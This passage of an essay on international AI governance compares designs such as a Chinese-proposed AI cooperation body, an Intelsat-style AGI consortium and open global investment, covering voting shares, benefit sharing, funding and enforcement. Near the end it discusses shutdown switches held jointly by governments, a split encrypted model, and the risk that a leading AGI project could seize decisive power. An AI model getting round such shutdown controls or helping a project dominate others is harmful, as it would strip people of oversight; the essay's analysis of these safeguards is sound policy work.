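China is building a more permanent body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Ten days after the Dialogue began, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls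 the organization an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. But China proposed it and will host it, so other members will want to know how easily they could outvote China.

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. It had 24 signatories after its June summit. A country looking for help with AI can therefore choose between a UN process that includes everyone but has little money, and two smaller groups that each serve a leading power's interests.

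### A few members or all of them

A small group of countries can agree faster than a large one. In the 1960s the United States wanted a worldwide satellite network, and it kept the negotiations out of the UN because it expected the Soviet Union to delay them and developing countries to insist on one vote each. It negotiated mainly with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. They signed the interim agreements for Intelsat, an organization that would own the satellites, in August 1964, two years after Congress authorized the project. This history comes from Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar.

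MacAskill has since drafted a treaty for a similar project to build artificial general intelligence, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project would start with nine founding countries. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea) are essential to making chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, even though it makes most of the world's advanced chips, so that China could more easily join later.

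The nine founders together have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of the world's population. MacAskill admits this is unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but he thinks the likely alternative is a single country deciding everything. He offers the idea tentatively and expects many of the details to be wrong.

Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models without permission would share 10% of its equity, half divided equally between countries and half by population. If the project paid out $1 trillion a year and about 190 countries qualified, each would receive about $263 million plus $6.10 per resident. Malawi would get about $400 million, or $18 a person, and India about $9.2 billion, or $6.30 a person. Small countries would get much more per person because half the equity is divided equally between countries.

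### When the largest investor can be outvoted

Members of Intelsat invested money, paid to use the satellites and received a return. They voted in proportion to their expected use, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes at first and guaranteed that it would never have less than 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes to come from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. For budgets, contracts, launches and a few other matters, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

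The general rule is simple. If the largest member holds a share *s* of the votes and a decision needs a share *t*, that member can pass the decision alone when *s* ≥ *t*. The others can pass it against that member's wishes only when

1 − *s* ≥ *t*

MacAskill would give the United States 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% in total. Countries in good standing would hold a reserved 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds, so neither the United States nor the other shareholders could make them alone.

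| US share of votes | Simple majority | Two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|
| 67.5% | The US decides alone | The US decides alone |
| 52% | The US decides alone | The US needs 14.7 points from others, who can't act without it |
| 40% | The others can outvote the US | The others can't act without the US |
| 30% | The others can outvote the US | The others can outvote the US if nearly all of them agree |

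The 52% row assumes that countries buy all of the remaining equity and that the reserved shares carry votes. The nine founders would then hold 67% together, barely over two thirds, so even a small founder could withhold its vote to win concessions unless other countries voted with the United States.

The 67.5% row shows a flaw in the draft. Companies may buy shares but can't vote with them. If they bought the whole 23%, only 77 points of equity would carry votes, and America's 52 would be more than two thirds of those, enough to decide everything by itself. In MacAskill's summary of the proposal, major decisions also need the agreement of six of the nine founders, which would prevent this, but his draft treaty omits that condition. The treaty could also set America's voting share directly instead of letting it depend on who buys shares.

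Intelsat's members capped the American share at 40% in 1973, when permanent agreements replaced the interim ones. The United States had expected to lose influence and accepted that in exchange for a quick start on favorable terms. It might not accept the same deal for AI if it expects its lead to grow.

Intelsat covered every continent by 1969 but later lost its members' support. It had to charge rich and poor countries the same prices, so when competitors forced its prices down in rich countries, they fell in poor ones too. By then rich members had other options and the Cold War had ended, and they privatized Intelsat in 2001. An AI consortium that overcharged rich members to help poor ones could similarly lose the rich members' support once they had an alternative.

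### Opening AI companies to the world's investors

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AI development to companies but letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Treaties could strengthen that promise, and companies could put some of their data centers abroad. Bostrom considers the model very imperfect but easier to achieve than a new intergovernmental project, because stock markets and property law already exist.

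In Bostrom's illustration, anyone could buy a company's Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Only citizens of countries that had agreed to responsible AI rules could buy Class B shares, with 10 votes each, and key parties would receive Class C shares, with 1,000 votes each. If 900 of every 1,000 shares were Class A, 99 were Class B and one was Class C, Class A holders would be entitled to 90% of the profits but cast only 31% of the votes, while Class C holders would cast 35%.

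Anthropic's listing has put part of this model into practice. Investors in many countries can now buy its shares, but its founders keep 50.1% of the vote. Bostrom suggests limiting each country's holding, perhaps to 20%, and hopes that rivals who own part of a project will have less reason to race against it.

He also estimates that the Gini coefficient for worldwide share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalized AI and gave every American an equal stake, it would be 0.96, because nearly 96% of the world's people would have nothing. This is a reasonable point against nationalization, but 0.90 is still extremely unequal. Governments and charities could buy shares for people who can't afford them, as Bostrom proposes. If the UN fund spent its whole $3 billion on Anthropic shares, it would own about 0.19% of the company at the share price of 3 December 2026. Spending 4% of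 the stake's value each year would provide $120 million.

The model depends on shareholders' rights surviving when the stakes are highest. Bostrom expects rich and influential people to defend those rights because they would own shares too. That seems plausible for dividends, but shareholders' rights wouldn't protect access. The US government cut off foreign users of Fable 5 without taking anybody's shares.

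### What earlier sharing schemes raised

Governments have tried several times to share the gains from something before they knew how large the gains would be.

| Scheme | Rule | Raised |
|---|---|---|
| International Seabed Authority (1982 treaty, revised 1994) | Companies that mine the deep seabed pay royalties for all countries to share | No royalties by the end of 2025 |
| Pandemic influenza framework (2011) | Companies that use the World Health Organization's flu samples owe $28 million a year between them, and vaccine makers promise part of their output in a pandemic | Most of the $28 million a year, plus contracts for future vaccine |
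| Pandemic Agreement (2025) | Participating manufacturers set aside 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation | Nothing by the end of 2025 |
| Cali Fund (2025) | Large companies that profit from genetic data "should" pay 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue | Reportedly about $1,000 in its first nine months |

The seabed rules originally required miners to sell their technology to developing countries and to an international mining company, which governments would fund. The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial countries stayed out too. In 1994, negotiators made concessions aimed mainly at the United States. They dropped the compulsory technology sales and the duty to fund the mining company, and let small groups of major consumers and investors block council decisions. Most rich countries then joined, but the US Senate never approved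 the treaty. In April 2025, Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under an American law for mining in international waters. There were no royalties because nobody had started commercial mining.

The influenza framework works better because companies need the virus samples it controls. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples after learning that companies might use them to make vaccines Indonesians couldn't afford. Under the framework adopted in 2011, manufacturers get samples from the World Health Organization's laboratories only if they accept its terms. The framework's largest promise remains untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since then.

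The Pandemic Agreement extends this idea to other diseases. Governments found it easier to agree on a percentage than on who must hand over what and when. When they adopted the agreement in May 2025, they left the details of exchanging samples for medicines to an annex due a year later. Countries can't ratify the agreement until they have adopted the annex.

The Cali Fund has the broadest rule but gives companies the weakest incentive to pay, because they can download genetic data from public databases whether they pay or not. If a similar fund for AI asked for 0.1% of revenue, Anthropic's payment would be about $68 million a year at its recent revenue pace, but it would face no consequences for paying nothing.

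A levy on AI developers would need leverage like the flu samples, and the best candidate is probably access to customers. Suppose a developer makes $20 billion a year in profit, $6 billion of it in a group of countries that demand 1% of the total. Paying would cost the developer $200 million and losing those markets would cost it $6 billion, so it should pay if it believes the countries would shut it out. But if customers in those countries gain $30 billion a year from its AI, shutting it out would cost them 150 times what the levy would raise. The threat is more believable when customers could switch to a cheap open-weight model that does most of the same work.

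### Income that doesn't depend on next year's budget

Most international bodies depend on their members' dues or gifts. Some reward larger donors with higher status. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Global Green Growth Institute*, for example, creates a class of "contributing members" for countries that give at least $15 million over three years. This encourages rich countries to pay, but it can make a body cautious about offending them.

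The United States pays 22% of the UN's regular budget and China about 20%. An AI fund that used the same scale and spent $3 billion a year would lose $660 million a year if the United States stopped paying. The fund would need almost $2 billion in reserve to cover that gap for three years. UN members lose their General Assembly vote once they owe two years' dues, which embarrasses a small country but has little effect on a large one with a Security Council veto.

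If a developer endowed an international fund by giving it shares outright, governments would not have to keep voting to finance it, but the fund would depend on the price of AI shares. To provide $3 billion a year, a fund that spends 4% of its assets annually would need $75 billion, which is less than the shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund were worth on 3 December.

### Enforcing the rules and letting members leave

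Ho and colleagues describe a range of enforcement methods. Countries can report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. They can review each other's laws, as they do for money laundering through the Financial Action Task Force, or let inspectors visit sites, as they do for nuclear material. Advanced AI needs large data centers, which are hard to hide, but countries may fear that inspectors will steal secrets.

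Penalties work best when members can apply them at their own borders. Countries can refuse flights from places that don't meet international aviation standards, and Ho and colleagues suggest similar import limits for AI. MacAskill would go further and bar countries that broke the rules from all AI-related trade. That might persuade a small country, but China could respond by trading with its own group.

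Some enforcement could be technical. MacAskill would give the leaders of every founding country a way to shut down the project's data centers. This is a strong safeguard against an American takeover, but it may also let one government demand concessions by threatening a shutdown. Bostrom's version requires several governments to act together. For example, nine countries could each hold a digital key and regularly send a signed message. The computers would keep running as long as at least four messages arrived, so shutting them down would require six countries to withhold their messages. Engineers would also have to prevent a host government with physical control of a building from removing the switch.

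Exit rules should let members leave but not gain by leaving. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear nonproliferation treaty in 2003 and kept the nuclear technology it had developed as a member. Hosted access to AI is safer in this respect because the body can end it when a member leaves.

Members may also leave without paying what they owe. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026 with about $260 million in dues unpaid, although Congress had made payment a condition of leaving when the country joined in 1948. An AI body could require members to deposit a year or two of dues in advance, which it would return only after they had met their obligations. A consortium could let a departing member sell its shares to the other members but not withdraw its capital while a data center was under construction.

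Members are less likely to leave if they know they can renegotiate. MacAskill's treaty would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of the project achieving artificial general intelligence, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Five years could be far too long, because by then whoever controlled the project might not need anyone else's agreement.

### Testing the designs

| Design | The leading country refuses to join | A member stops paying | The body becomes too powerful |
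|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | It can still report, but with less access to unreleased models | Others can cover its small budget | Unlikely, since it can't give orders |
| Forum or framework convention | Others can agree on protocols, which don't bind the leader | Meetings continue, but paid programs may stop | Unlikely until a protocol grants it powers |
| Standards organization | The leader's companies comply only where members make it a condition of sale | It carries out fewer inspections | It could shut out competitors, so companies need a right of appeal |
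| Global fund or Frontier AI Collaborative | It can buy AI elsewhere, but may lose the best systems | Recipients lose services unless it has reserves | Officials could favor friendly governments |
| Joint safety laboratory | It loses many of the best researchers and models | Research slows | It could end up building dangerous systems itself |
| Intelsat-style consortium | It becomes one more competitor in the race | A large training run could stall | This is its most serious danger |
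| Open global investment | Companies elsewhere can still open their shares to the world | There are no dues, and an investor can sell to another | The company could outgrow its regulators |

The designs that best survive an American or Chinese refusal to join have the least power over either country. A fund could continue for decades without them if it had its own assets and wasn't tied to one supplier. By contrast, the consortium would control the most important technology in the world if it worked, but without the United States it would lack most of the leading developers and computing power.

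Success could also undermine the governance of an international body that builds advanced AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AI far beyond human ability might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm every other military and stop anyone else from catching up. At some point, that project would decide what happened next for the world. The essay acknowledges that this is speculative. But if it is even roughly right, the body's voting rules would matter only as long as the people running its AI systems obeyed them.

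MacAskill would split the encrypted model between the founders, so that nobody could use it unless six of the nine agreed. The treaty would also forbid training the AI to be loyal to any one country or person. These measures protect the founders from each other, but they don't protect the other 91% of humanity if six founders agree to dominate everyone else. A consortium would need an outside check, such as inspectors from nonmember countries who can see its records, or a rule that it must share its models after a fixed time. Keeping several independent developers would avoid the danger of a single project, but it would continue the race that the consortium is supposed to end.

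### Whether any body could bind the United States or China

Skeptics think these designs miss the main difficulty, that nobody can force a great power to keep a promise. The United States has stayed out of the 1982 seabed treaty for more than 40 years and won an exemption from much of the global minimum tax. In September 2025, the White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that the United States rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies. China joined the seabed treaty but ignored a 2016 ruling against its South China Sea claims by a tribunal under that treaty.

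Negotiations are also slow. Countries spent nine years writing the Law of the Sea convention and another twelve bringing it into force. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue grew about thirteenfold in one year. Baerbock herself called agreement among the UN's 193 members "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

Great powers sometimes accept binding limits. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, with international inspectors checking the work. Limits on AI would be harder to accept, because AI is very useful to the American military, which had little use for chemical weapons by 2023.

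Intelsat is a more encouraging precedent, since the United States had the technology and money to build a satellite network alone but chose to work with partners. It wanted developing countries on its side in the Cold War and needed other countries to accept ground stations. The United States depends on allies even more for AI, because Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips and the Dutch company ASML makes machines essential to TSMC. MacAskill and Hadshar think this gives allies real bargaining power, particularly if they negotiate as a group. That power will shrink if the United States builds up its own chip industry, so allies who want a say in American AI have a reason to negotiate soon.

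A body can also be useful without binding the United States or China. Many countries follow the Financial Action Task Force's rules without being full members because they consider it in their interest. If enough countries required the same safety tests before a developer could sell to their hospitals and banks, American and Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to pass them. As skeptics point out, this wouldn't stop either government from building a secret military system. But shared requirements could still get a small country's health ministry better terms than it could negotiate alone.
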